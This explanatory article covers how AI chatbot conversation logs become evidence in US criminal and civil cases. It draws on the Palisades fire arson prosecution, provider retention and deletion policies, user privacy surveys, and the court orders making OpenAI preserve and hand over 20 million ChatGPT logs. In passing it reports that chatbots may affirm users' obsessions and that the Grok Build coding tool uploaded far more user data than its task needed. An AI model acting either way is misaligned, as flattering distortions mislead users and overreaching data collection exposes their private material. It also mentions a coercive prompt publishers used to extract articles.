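# AI conversation logs as evidence in criminal and civil proceedings

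## What a chat log contains and how it can reach a court

A chat log is the stored record of a conversation with an AI system such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. It contains the user's prompts, the system's outputs, the time of each, and data about the account. In the United States, police, prosecutors and parties to lawsuits now use these records as evidence, much as they have long used emails, text messages and search histories.

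One such exchange took place on 1 January 2025, as Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, walked down a hillside above Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles where a brush fire had just started. At about 12:17 a.m. his phone connected to 911, and during the call he typed into the ChatGPT app, "Are you at fault if a fire is lift because of your cigarettes" (he meant "lit"). The output was "Yes", followed by an explanation. A federal agent quoted the exchange in a sworn statement attached to the *Criminal Complaint* (2025) that opened the arson case against Rinderknecht in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. Investigators had ruled out smoking as the cause, and the agent interpreted the question as an attempt to create evidence of an innocent explanation for the fire. A jury later found Rinderknecht guilty, according to CBS News' *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in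 Palisades Fire case* (2026).

### What the record holds

Besides the words, a chat log records the time of each message, which lets investigators compare the conversation with other timed records. A camera first picked up the Palisades hillside fire at 12:12:01 a.m., and the phone carrier's data showed where Rinderknecht made his 911 calls. The agent could therefore place the cigarette question about five minutes after the first glow and almost at the bottom of the trail. According to Above the Law's *Arrested Man Learns ChatGPT Isn’t His Lawyer So Much As It’s Evidence* (2025), police in Missouri had both a ChatGPT conversation and phone data for a teenager they suspected of vandalising 17 cars in a university car park. The phone data put him near the car park at 2:49 a.m. and near his apartment at 4:04.

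A log can also contain files. Users upload contracts, photographs and medical reports, and the system may return images or documents. The agent in the Rinderknecht case reproduced a picture that ChatGPT had generated in July 2024 from a long prompt for a "dystopian painting" with a burning forest on one side. The conversation is also linked to account and device data, typically a name or email address, payment details, the type of device and the internet address from which the user connected. These data help to establish who was typing, which may be unclear from the text alone. Some services also keep standing instructions and remembered facts about the user, and feed them to the model along with each prompt. A transcript that omits them may not show what led to an output.

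Logs from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, also record actions. Depending on the product, the log may list the web pages the agent opened, the commands it ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent. Unlike the log of an ordinary conversation, this evidence raises the question of whether the user asked for a particular step or the software took it unprompted.

A court filing usually includes only an extract from this material, sometimes an inexact one. The agent in the Rinderknecht case quoted the cigarette question twice, once with a full stop and once with a question mark, and left out the explanation that followed "Yes". He also cautioned that, unless he indicated otherwise, he was relating conversations "in substance and in part only". None of that is improper in a document meant only to justify an arrest, but it gives the reader an incomplete record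 of the conversation.

### How a log differs from a search history

Courts already see internet search histories as evidence, and Levenson reported in *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* that legal experts think the law treats chat logs in much the same way. At Brian Walshe's trial for murdering his wife, Massachusetts prosecutors showed the jury his Google searches, including "10 ways to dispose of a dead body", and the jury convicted him. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) groups chat logs with earlier kinds of digital evidence, including recordings from an Amazon Echo speaker that Amazon at first refused to give to prosecutors in an Arkansas murder case but later provided.

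A search history, though, is a list of fragments. The two murder trials of Karen Read, whom a jury acquitted of the most serious charges, turned in part on what a witness had meant by searching how long it takes "to die in cold". The query by itself could not settle the matter. In a chat log each entry has neighbours. Florida prosecutors allege that Hisham Abugharbieh, whom they have charged with murdering two graduate students, asked ChatGPT what happens if someone puts a human in a black garbage bag and throws it in a dumpster. The output, as Levenson relates from the affidavit, was that this sounded dangerous. The next prompt was "How would they find out." As a search those five words would mean almost nothing; after the earlier question and its answer, prosecutors can argue that they show a concern with detection. (Abugharbieh had not entered a plea when the article appeared.)

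The chatbot's replies are the more novel part of the log. Jurors at Rinderknecht's first trial heard that ChatGPT had rejected some of the burning cityscapes he asked for as too violent, and that he had cursed at it, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). A warning or refusal in the log can become evidence of what the user knew from that moment on. But the replies can also help the user. As Malkin notes, chatbots encourage people to put their thoughts into words and may affirm or build on their obsessions, so a disturbing passage may partly reflect the reply just before it. Reading a prompt fairly therefore requires the preceding reply. If that reply is missing, rerunning the prompt that produced it will not reliably recover it, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

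People also write to chatbots at a length and in a tone that they seldom use in a search box. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports the lead investigator's testimony that Rinderknecht had used ChatGPT as a "diary", with entries such as "Why am I so angry all the time?" Browsing records are often better than chat logs at showing what a person did next, because they can show what the person opened and how often. Google's records in the same case show nine plays of one song in four days.

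### The legal terms

In a *criminal case*, the government prosecutes a person for an offence and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a *civil case*, one party sues another, usually for money or for an order to do or stop doing something, and normally needs to show only that its version is more likely true than not. The parties can use different legal tools to obtain a log in each kind of case.

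The main civil tool is *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant material from the other and from third parties. Demands must be proportionate to the needs of the case, and a judge settles disputes about their scope. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment discrimination suit in Michigan, the defendants learned that the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, was using ChatGPT to prepare court filings. They asked the judge to order the plaintiff to hand over all the AI logs, according to NAAG (2026), the association of US state attorneys general. Criminal cases also have discovery, but it is narrower and mostly requires the prosecution to give material to the defence.

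A *subpoena* is a formal demand for documents or testimony. Lawyers and prosecutors can usually issue one without a judge first finding probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis to believe that a crime has occurred or that a search will turn up evidence of it. The recipient can ask a court to cancel or narrow the subpoena. A *warrant* is more powerful and harder to get. A judge authorises a search after finding probable cause, and limits it to described places or data. Only the government can obtain a warrant. Investigators in the Rinderknecht case obtained more than 40, for his home, car and digital records, according to Luciano-Adams.

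A *protective order* limits who may see material that the parties exchange and what they may do with it. For instance, a judge might let the opposing lawyers and their experts read a set of conversations but not publish any part of them. *Privilege* lets a person withhold certain confidential communications altogether, even if they are relevant. The best-known example is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice.

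*Admissibility* is whether the judge or jury deciding the case may consider an item. A party can obtain a log lawfully and still be unable to use it as evidence, for example because it has little to do with the dispute or because nobody can show that it is genuine. A judge may also admit evidence for one purpose and not another. At Rinderknecht's first trial, Judge Anne Hwang told jurors that they could consider his ChatGPT records on motive, state of mind or intent, but not as evidence of the central arson claims.

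### Where the copies sit

A prompt typed on a phone goes to the provider's servers, where the model produces the reply, so the provider handles the conversation from the start. A user who has logged in can reopen it later on any device. Most large services also let users export their history as a file, and many let them create a shared link, a web page that shows the conversation to anyone who has the address. People also copy conversations by taking screenshots.

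The rules for obtaining a chat log depend on who holds it. Police generally need a warrant or the owner's consent to search a phone. A company that stores other people's communications may fall under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute that restricts when it can disclose their contents. The Act does not restrict users from disclosing their own conversations, so civil litigants tend to seek logs from the user first.

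| Where the copy sits | Who controls it | Usual route in a criminal case | Usual route in a civil case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | The company that runs the chatbot | Warrant, subpoena or other legal demand to the company | Discovery request to the user, who can export the log; less often, a subpoena to the company |
| Phone or computer | The user | Warrant, or the user's consent | Discovery request to the user |
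| Workplace account | The employer | Warrant or subpoena to the employer, or voluntary handover | Discovery request or subpoena to the employer |
| Export, screenshot or shared link | The user and anyone who received it | Warrant, subpoena or voluntary handover | Discovery request or subpoena to whoever has it |

Users' devices have been a more important source of chat logs than the legal contest over company servers might suggest. Many of the transcripts that journalists found for the August 2026 Washington Post article *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* came from users' own phones and computers. A Missouri man had agreed to let an officer search his phone without a warrant. In a Michigan case, the lawyer offered his client's devices to show that the defence had nothing to hide. Such consent removes the need for a warrant, and the provider may never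 learn of the search.

Workplace accounts are easy to overlook. Employers manage them, and Anthropic, for example, gives some administrators tools to see chats and files. A company other than OpenAI or Anthropic may also hold the log. In a Virginia murder case, the defendant had asked his question to My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, so Snapchat was the natural place to look for a server copy.

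A single conversation can exist in several of these places at once. While walking down the hill, Rinderknecht made a three-minute screen recording that captured his attempts to reach 911 and the cigarette question. Axios' *Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city* (2025) also quoted a statement, evidently from OpenAI, that the company had "responded to standard law enforcement requests" about him. Each side can check copies with separate origins against one another. Deleting a conversation in the app may still leave a screenshot, an export or, for a time that depends on the provider's policy, a server copy.

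Some logs reach the police without any demand. The Post found a handful of instances of AI companies reporting disturbing content to law enforcement.

### How often logs reach court

No official body appears to count these cases. The best available figure comes from The Washington Post, which searched public records and local news stories and found a dozen court cases over the previous two years in which the public record cited chatbot transcripts. By comparison, Malkin puts the number of people using ChatGPT every week in early 2026 at 900 million.

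The count is best read as a minimum, because the method can find a log only if someone quoted it in a public document or a reporter noticed it. It therefore picks up murders and wildfires more readily than contract disputes and divorces. Much of what parties obtain never becomes public, because lawyers exchange discovery material directly and file only the parts they need for an argument. A protective order may keep even those parts out of public view. Most US criminal cases end in a guilty plea and most civil suits settle or end before trial, so a damaging log can shape the outcome without anyone presenting it at trial. Police may also use a conversation as a lead and then build the case on the evidence they find by following it.

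Investigators went through more than 8,000 of Rinderknecht's interactions with ChatGPT, but the complaint quotes only three of his prompts. In a civil copyright suit, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give 20 million conversations to lawyers for The New York Times. That order would add at most one to a count of cases, and hardly any of the people who wrote those prompts will see their words in a courtroom.

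In one respect, the Post's figure may overstate the use of chat logs as evidence. It counts transcripts that someone cited, but a citation in a charging document doesn't mean a judge let a jury see the log. The count is therefore a poor guide to how often logs have persuaded anyone.

### From storage to verdict

Whether a log matters depends on five questions, which usually arise in roughly the same order. The first is whether a copy still exists. When investigators began work on the Palisades fire on 10 January 2025, Verizon no longer had its location data for New Year's Eve, but ChatGPT prompts from the previous summer survived. The second is whether the party that wants the copy can get it. Even with 40 warrants, the agents never gained access to the full contents of Rinderknecht's iCloud account.

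The next issue is privilege, which a person normally has to claim before the other side reads the material, although arguments about it can continue long afterwards. NAAG explains that a defendant named Heppner failed to establish privilege for his conversations with Claude, in part because his lawyer had not directed him to use the chatbot. An unprivileged log must still be admissible. Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, filed motions to keep some of the ChatGPT evidence from the jury, and told CNN that such logs are "neither a confession nor a crime scene".

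Jurors who have heard the same evidence can disagree about what a chat log proves. Rinderknecht's first trial ended without a verdict in June 2026, with ten of the 12 jurors in favour of acquittal, according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026). TechSpot reported that one juror said afterwards that she did not think the logs proved anything, and that she talked to the chatbot all the time herself. A second jury convicted him on 20 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026). Jurors do not give reasons for a guilty verdict, so the conviction does not show how much weight they gave to anything he had typed.

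## How long providers keep conversations, and what users believe

Investigators in 2025 could still read prompts that Jonathan Rinderknecht had typed into ChatGPT in July 2024, partly because OpenAI keeps an ordinary conversation until the user deletes it. Some other providers set a time limit, but most make exceptions under which they may keep conversations longer. Whether a chat log still exists when someone demands it depends on the service, the settings and what the user did with the conversation afterwards.

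### From prompt to deletion

For personal accounts, ChatGPT keeps conversations until the user deletes them, and archiving them does not change how long they are kept, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, conversations with its Gemini assistant expire after 18 months by default, but the user can choose three months, 36 months or no limit. The saved activity can also include uploaded files, information from websites the user visited with Gemini, and the general location of the device.

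The provider may copy the conversation into the material it uses to train later models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that if a user allows this, the company may keep the data for up to five years in de-identified form (without the details that tie it to a person). The five-year period covers only chats that the user starts or resumes after turning the setting on. When Anthropic introduced the setting in 2025, existing users had until 8 October to accept or decline if they wanted to keep using Claude. Deleting a chat later keeps it out of future training, but does not remove it from training runs already in progress or from finished models. This last point matters more for privacy than for evidence, because a model is not an archive of the conversations used to train it.

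Some companies use conversations for advertising too. Meta (2025) announced that in most regions it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the content and ads they see, starting on 16 December 2025. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

Software also checks conversations for breaches of the provider's rules. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, the company may keep the prompts and outputs for up to two years and the scores the software gave them for up to seven. The flag alone triggers the longer period, so a novelist's question about poisons could be kept longer than ordinary chats if the software misjudged it. If the conversation has been deleted but the score remains, the score might show an investigator that the software flagged something, but not what the user wrote. OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe lists monitoring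 content as one of the ways the company prevents fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

Google sends a subset of conversations to human reviewers, including outside contractors, who judge whether the answers were inaccurate or harmful. It disconnects each chat from the user's account before contractors see it, then keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Users of the older version of Microsoft's consumer Copilot app cannot opt out of human review. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, says a limited number of its staff may read conversations to improve the model, investigate misuse or meet legal obligations (xAI, 2025).

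When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it for the user during that time. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, and those it must keep for security or legal reasons. The legal exception applied on a large scale for part of 2025, when a court order suspended OpenAI's deletions.

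Deleting a ChatGPT conversation may leave behind files uploaded to it, such as a contract, because ChatGPT can save them separately in a library, where they stay until the user deletes them too. OpenAI's backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 more days. The company gives no separate backup period for chats.

### The current rules of six providers

Business customers have separate terms, which cover workplace accounts and the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to a model. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that administrators of its Enterprise and Edu products decide how long to keep content, and that the company removes API prompts and outputs from its logs after 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same period for its API, with exceptions. Microsoft lets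 an organisation's administrators search employees' Copilot interactions and set the retention period.

Some business customers also negotiate *zero data retention*, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor outputs. The provider would then have no conversation to produce under a subpoena, although the customer may keep its own log. These agreements may not cover every model. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs for its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform, to support its safety work. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), Anthropic did this despite having zero-retention agreements with several business customers.

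ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes xAI's privacy policy of May 2026 in *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days* and xAI's business terms in *User Content Deleted Within 30 Days*. It also quotes Meta's general privacy policy, under which Meta keeps information as long as it needs it and decides case by case. An exception is Meta's newer Incognito Chat, which the company's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* describes as a mode in which Meta doesn't save the conversation and can't read it.

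The table gives the date of each policy or, for an undated page, the month in which the wording was current.

| Provider and date | Default period | Temporary chats | After the user deletes | If the user allows training | Flagged chats | Business and API terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Until the user deletes | Up to 30 days | Leaves the account at once; erasure within 30 days, with exceptions | No separate period | No fixed period; security exception | Administrators set the period for Enterprise and Edu; 30 days for API logs; nothing under zero retention (October 2025) |
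| Anthropic, July 2026 | As long as "reasonably necessary", or until the user deletes | No separate period; no use for training | Leaves the history at once; erasure within 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Text up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | 30 days for the API, with exceptions (undated); 30 days for Mythos-class models (June 2026) |
| Google, May 2026 | 18 months; user can choose 3, 36 or no limit | 72 hours | No fixed period in the notice; reviewed chats stay | Up to 3 years for chats that people review | Up to 3 years if people review them; longer for security or abuse | Work and school accounts may have different terms (May 2026) |
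| Microsoft, new Copilot app, August 2026 | No fixed period | No separate rule | Leaves the history; no erasure period | No training of foundation models | No fixed period | Administrators set the period (undated) |
| Microsoft, older Copilot app, 2026 | 18 months | No separate rule | User can delete at any time; no erasure period | No separate period | Human review; no fixed period | As above |
| Meta, November 2026 | As long as Meta needs it | Not saved in Incognito Chat (May 2026) | User no longer sees the chats; no erasure period | No separate period | No fixed period | In chats with businesses, a reset command deletes the conversation for all sides (undated) |
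| xAI, May 2025; deletion rule reconfirmed May 2026 | As long as the user wishes | Up to 30 days | Erasure within 30 days, with exceptions | No separate period | No fixed period; safety exception | 30 days after the session, with exceptions (2026) |

The usual retention window after deletion is 30 days, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI commit to it for consumer chats. Of the six providers, only Anthropic publishes a specific retention period for flagged conversations. The other five cover flagged conversations under a general exception for security, safety or legal reasons, and an outsider cannot tell how long they keep them.

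Providers keep temporary chats for different lengths of time. If police obtained a warrant a week after a temporary chat, OpenAI might still have a copy, but Google's standard 72-hour retention period would have ended. Google uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its replies, and stores the chat for the full 72 hours partly in case of a system failure. If a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat, which lasts until the user deletes it.

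These rules change often, so the date of a conversation matters. Microsoft's older app keeps conversations for 18 months by default, but Microsoft has published no comparable figure for the version it released on 18 August 2026. Microsoft trained its foundation models on conversations in the older app unless the user opted out or belonged to an excluded group, but it does not train them on conversations in the new one.

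A provider can also delete data on its own initiative. In July 2026, SpaceXAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to delete all the user data the company had received up to then. "Zero anything whatsoever will remain," he wrote, as Axios reported. His promise followed a test that showed the coding tool Grok Build uploading 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Deleting so much data protects users from leaks, but it can also destroy material that a litigant, or a user trying to prove innocence, might later need.

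### What "deleted" can mean

When a user deletes a conversation, the provider may only hide it from the user and keep a copy that it can hand over. In its instructions for deleting all chats, Meta tells users "You'll no longer see chats, prompts or media" in the history section. Meta may well erase the data too, but it does not commit there to doing so by any date. It uses stronger wording for typed commands. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) described one that would "delete information shared in any chat with an AI" on Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp, and Meta states that a similar command in chats with businesses deletes the conversation for Meta and the business as well.

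A conversation may also be queued for deletion. ConductAtlas' *Private Chat Queued For Deletion Up To 30 Days* quotes xAI's terms on this. A copy exists until the provider's systems delete it, and a legal demand that arrives before then can stop the deletion. Microsoft's Copilot also keeps some data recoverable before deletion. When a user turns off personalisation based on past chats, Microsoft waits 30 days before deleting what Copilot had inferred about the user. Microsoft says that turning the setting back on within that time cancels the deletion.

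*Separated from the account* means that the provider keeps the text but removes its link to the user. Google's reviewed chats are the clearest example. Police who ask for everything in a named person's account would probably not receive such a copy, because a search by account would not find it. The text may still identify the writer if it includes a name, an employer or an unusual set of events. A party that wants a large sample of conversations, as The New York Times did in its copyright suit, does not need the account link. xAI's exception also covers pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the user's identity. Anyone who holds the key to the code may be able to restore the link.

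A provider has no text to hand over only if it has erased the conversation from both its live systems and its backups. Even then, safety scores, separately saved files, or copies outside the provider's control may remain. A person facing a lawsuit also takes a legal risk by deleting conversations after a duty to preserve evidence has begun.

Users cannot easily tell these outcomes apart, because a deleted conversation disappears from their list in every case.

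### What researchers found in the policies

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the documents governing six chatbots in May 2025: Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT. They started with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to more specific policies. Because some of these had too little information about the chatbot, the researchers opened new accounts and collected the documents shown to new users. They then coded the texts by hand, mainly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law, which all six companies must follow for Californian users.

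All six providers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept the data indefinitely. The rules were also spread across several documents, at least six in OpenAI's case. A user who wanted to know how long a provider would keep a conversation might have to compare a general policy, a help article and a settings page, and even then the policies often lacked essential information.

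Some of these findings are out of date. Anthropic has since asked its users directly to choose whether their chats are used for training, and Microsoft has stopped training foundation models on chats in its new app. The study also describes what companies wrote, which may differ from what their systems do. Its point about missing information still appears to hold, since many cells in the table above have no fixed period.

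### What users expect

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. On average, respondents disagreed that their conversations would remain private and agreed that this worried them. When asked to classify 14 kinds of personal information, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave to emails or social media posts.

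Many confided in the chatbot anyway. In the same survey, 47.0% reported discussing health and wellness with ChatGPT, 35.3% personal finances and 12.7% legal guidance. The last figure represents only about 38 people, but their conversations are the ones an opponent in a lawsuit would most like to read. Because the survey covered only people who already used ChatGPT, it cannot show how far worry about privacy deters people from using chatbots.

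Tran and colleagues also tested experimentally which uses of their data people would accept. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how concerning each was. The researchers randomly varied seven features, including the recipient (such as a hospital, a technology company or a government agency), the purpose, and whether the user had consented. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made sharing more acceptable. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, even though the purposes ranged from improving the service to advertising and fighting terrorism.

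Legal disclosure does badly by these standards, because a warrant for one person's account usually produces conversations with the name attached, and the police do not ask that person's permission. None of the recipients in the experiment was a court or a police force, and people might accept disclosure in a murder inquiry that they would reject in a divorce. Still, nothing in the results suggests that users would be more comfortable just because the recipient was a public body.

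Users are sceptical about deletion as well. Tran and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which people doubted that they could permanently delete their chats. In a later interview study, *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), about half the participants wanted to know who could access their conversations. One wanted an outside body to confirm that temporary chats were gone, because "until it's really been confirmed that it's gone, you don't really know". Another wanted to lock certain conversations so that they would "stay private no matter what". No provider can promise that while it holds a readable copy, because a court may order the provider to hand it over.

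Users' expectations also tend to differ from providers' policies over particular features, when a button or label misleads them about what the system does. In its May 2025 FAQ, for example, xAI told Grok users that they controlled where they shared a conversation, and that search engines might index a link if they posted it publicly. Three months later, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's website had been automatically publishing the links created by its share button and leaving them open to search engines, apparently without users' knowledge. A user who meant to send a chat to one friend had in effect made it available to investigators without a warrant. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posted shared Nova chats for search engines to index, though without the user's name.

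Users may also misunderstand the word "temporary", since a chat that never appears in their history may stay on the provider's servers for a month. The training setting can cause similar confusion, because turning it off generally stops the company from using later chats to improve its models but not from storing them. Google is unusual in linking training to retention. Turning off its Keep Activity setting keeps future chats out of training, unless the user submits feedback, and cuts the standard retention period to 72 hours.

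There is much less evidence on whether people think the law protects their conversations. Tran and colleagues asked about privacy in general, so a respondent who doubted that chats would stay private may have been thinking of hackers or advertisers rather than subpoenas. Company wording could mislead someone who reads only part of it. In its FAQ for the older Copilot app, Microsoft explains how it protects data during training and assures users that their interactions "are kept private and are not disclosed without your permission", but it mentions no exception there for legal demands. Google states more directly, in the part of its notice for European and British users, that it will process Gemini data to comply with legal process or an "enforceable governmental request".

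## Court orders to preserve and hand over logs in bulk

In 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence in a copyright dispute. For about four and a half months, the order prevented the company from erasing them within 30 days, as it had promised users. The same court later made OpenAI give the opposing lawyers 20 million other conversations, probably written almost entirely by people with no connection to the case.

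### Why the publishers wanted the logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The Daily News and seven sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting and other publishers brought similar suits. These cases are now being handled together with suits by book authors in the Southern District of New York. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages discovery. A party can object to her rulings on it before Stein, who may set a ruling aside only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

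The publishers allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users. Training data cannot prove the second claim, because a model may learn from an article without ever repeating it. The publishers had themselves prompted ChatGPT to produce passages from their articles. In a June filing, OpenAI (2025) replied that they had used absurd tactics, such as threatening to murder a kitten unless the model completed an article word for word. It added that the Times had admitted its examples did not show how the average user behaves. Logs of real conversations could show whether ordinary users receive such outputs.

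The logs also matter to OpenAI's main defence, *fair use*, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. One factor is the effect on the market for the original work. The more people read the news on ChatGPT instead of subscribing, the weaker OpenAI's position is against the publishers.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

The publishers call themselves the News Plaintiffs in court papers. According to a motion that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed, the Times reminded OpenAI in January 2024 of its duty to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI answered in February that keeping every prompt and output indefinitely would be neither feasible nor proportionate. According to OpenAI, the Times then raised no objection for ten months.

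In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She refused, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. She also asked for the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". The publishers tried again in May, with figures suggesting that many conversations had been deleted. In her *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep them without a court order. She directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

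The term "output log data" covered prompts as well as outputs. OpenAI had to store the conversations separately, but the order did not give the publishers access to them. Later rulings would decide whether anyone outside OpenAI could read them.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider two days later, arguing that the deleted conversations would add nothing useful because it already kept tens of billions of others. That holds only if the deleted conversations resemble the ones that remain. In a second *Order* on 16 May, Wang (2025) declined to assume this and returned to a hypothetical she had raised in January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If many users did this, the surviving logs would understate infringement. Drawing a larger sample from them would reduce random error but not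 that bias.

Wang left open the questions of relevance and proportionality, and invited proposals for testing whether deleted conversations differed from the rest. At a hearing on 27 May, she approved OpenAI's plan for this comparison, and OpenAI had to continue preserving conversations in the meantime. According to OpenAI, she also clarified that the order covered only consumer ChatGPT and the API.

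OpenAI filed its objection with Judge Stein on 3 June. It cited an earlier New York decision that courts should not ordinarily order preservation without "some substantial basis" for believing it would be useful. It pointed out that the publishers had produced no evidence that people who extract news articles delete more of their chats. Its argument about the API was stronger. API customers cannot choose which logs to delete, since all of them expire on the same 30-day schedule, so the fear that users would delete logs to hide what they had done did not apply.

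Stein denied the objection at a hearing on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they might be infringing copyright. He did not need proof that any user had done so. Courts can seldom demand such proof when deciding whether to preserve evidence, because the deleted chats are themselves the best evidence of what they contain.

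### How the duty ended, and the European exemption

The two sides negotiated an end to the order, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume ordinary deletion as of 26 September but required it to keep the data it had already set aside. The agreement gives no date when OpenAI may delete that data.

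Under the agreement, OpenAI no longer has to keep the preserved data from requests made from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. However, it must continue to preserve logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, wherever the user is. Most of the domains appear to belong to small news sites, though the list also includes the social network Parler.

European data protection law gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data. The right has limits, including one for data needed in legal claims, but Wang did not examine in either of her May orders whether that limit covered a lawsuit in New York. She told OpenAI to keep the data despite any such law. While the order was in force, OpenAI had to keep a chat deleted by a user in Paris just as it did for a user in Chicago. The later exemption removed the conflict by agreement, without a ruling on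 which obligation should prevail. A provider in a similar case could again face a US order to keep a conversation and a European duty to erase it.

### How 20 million conversations became the sample

During the dispute over deleted chats, the parties also argued about the ones OpenAI still had. OpenAI compresses older conversations and moves them to offline storage, where it can search them only by a few details, such as the date. OpenAI (2025) said in a December brief that finding every mention of The New York Times would mean decompressing billions of conversations. Both sides accepted that they would have to work from a sample.

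The publishers and OpenAI disagreed about the size of the sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, OpenAI offered 20 million in June, and the publishers then asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's figure. In August they gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, chosen from a catalogue that described the conversations without showing their text. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. The sample therefore can't be used to determine whether deleted conversations contain more infringement, which was the question behind the preservation order.

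OpenAI has described the number of logs it holds only as "tens of billions", so the table uses 20 billion and 90 billion as the low and high totals. The last column uses rates from the publishers' request for 120 million logs, in which they and their expert estimated that between one and six in every 100,000 conversations would be relevant to their works.

| Sample | Share of 20 billion logs | Share of 90 billion logs | Conversations expected to involve the publishers' works |
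|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (OpenAI's offer) | 0.1% | 0.02% | 200 to 1,200 |
| 120 million (the publishers' motion) | 0.6% | 0.13% | 1,200 to 7,200 |
| 1.4 billion (the publishers' first proposal) | 7% | 1.6% | 14,000 to 84,000 |

Even the smallest sample, 20 million conversations, is large enough to estimate how often these rare conversations occur. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a random sample of that size would usually contain between 172 and 228 relevant conversations, an error of about 14% either way. A sample of 120 million would cut the error to about 6%. At rates of one to six in 100,000, between 200,000 and 1.2 million of 20 billion conversations would involve the publishers' works.

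In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI replied that it had agreed only to create a pool for searching, and the publishers accused it of going back on its word. OpenAI then proposed that the parties search the sample using search terms and *n-gram matching*, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in an article. OpenAI would hand over the matching conversations. For the rest, the publishers would receive only labels from *classifiers*, programs that sort conversations by features such as topic or purpose.

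By the publishers' own estimates, this would have reduced the disclosure from 20 million conversations to roughly 1,000 at most. But n-gram matching is best at finding near-verbatim copying and could miss a close paraphrase. The publishers would also have had trouble checking the classifiers' labels without reading some of the labeled conversations. They told the court that negotiating searches raised work product concerns because it might expose their lawyers' thinking. OpenAI answered that both sides had already agreed on searches elsewhere in the case without that problem.

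Wang's order, which reached the parties on 10 November, required OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. She said the company had not explained why existing safeguards would not adequately protect its users' privacy. She also cited a California case in which music publishers obtained a sample of five million records from Anthropic. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, and that the judge in that case had therefore never weighed the privacy of the people in it.

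### Relevance, proportionality and control

Federal rules allow discovery of material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case, and in a party's possession, custody or control. Control caused little difficulty for consumer conversations because OpenAI stores them on its own systems and can still access a deleted chat while a copy exists. However, OpenAI maintained that it did not have possession, custody or control of ChatGPT Enterprise logs, whose retention is up to its business customers.

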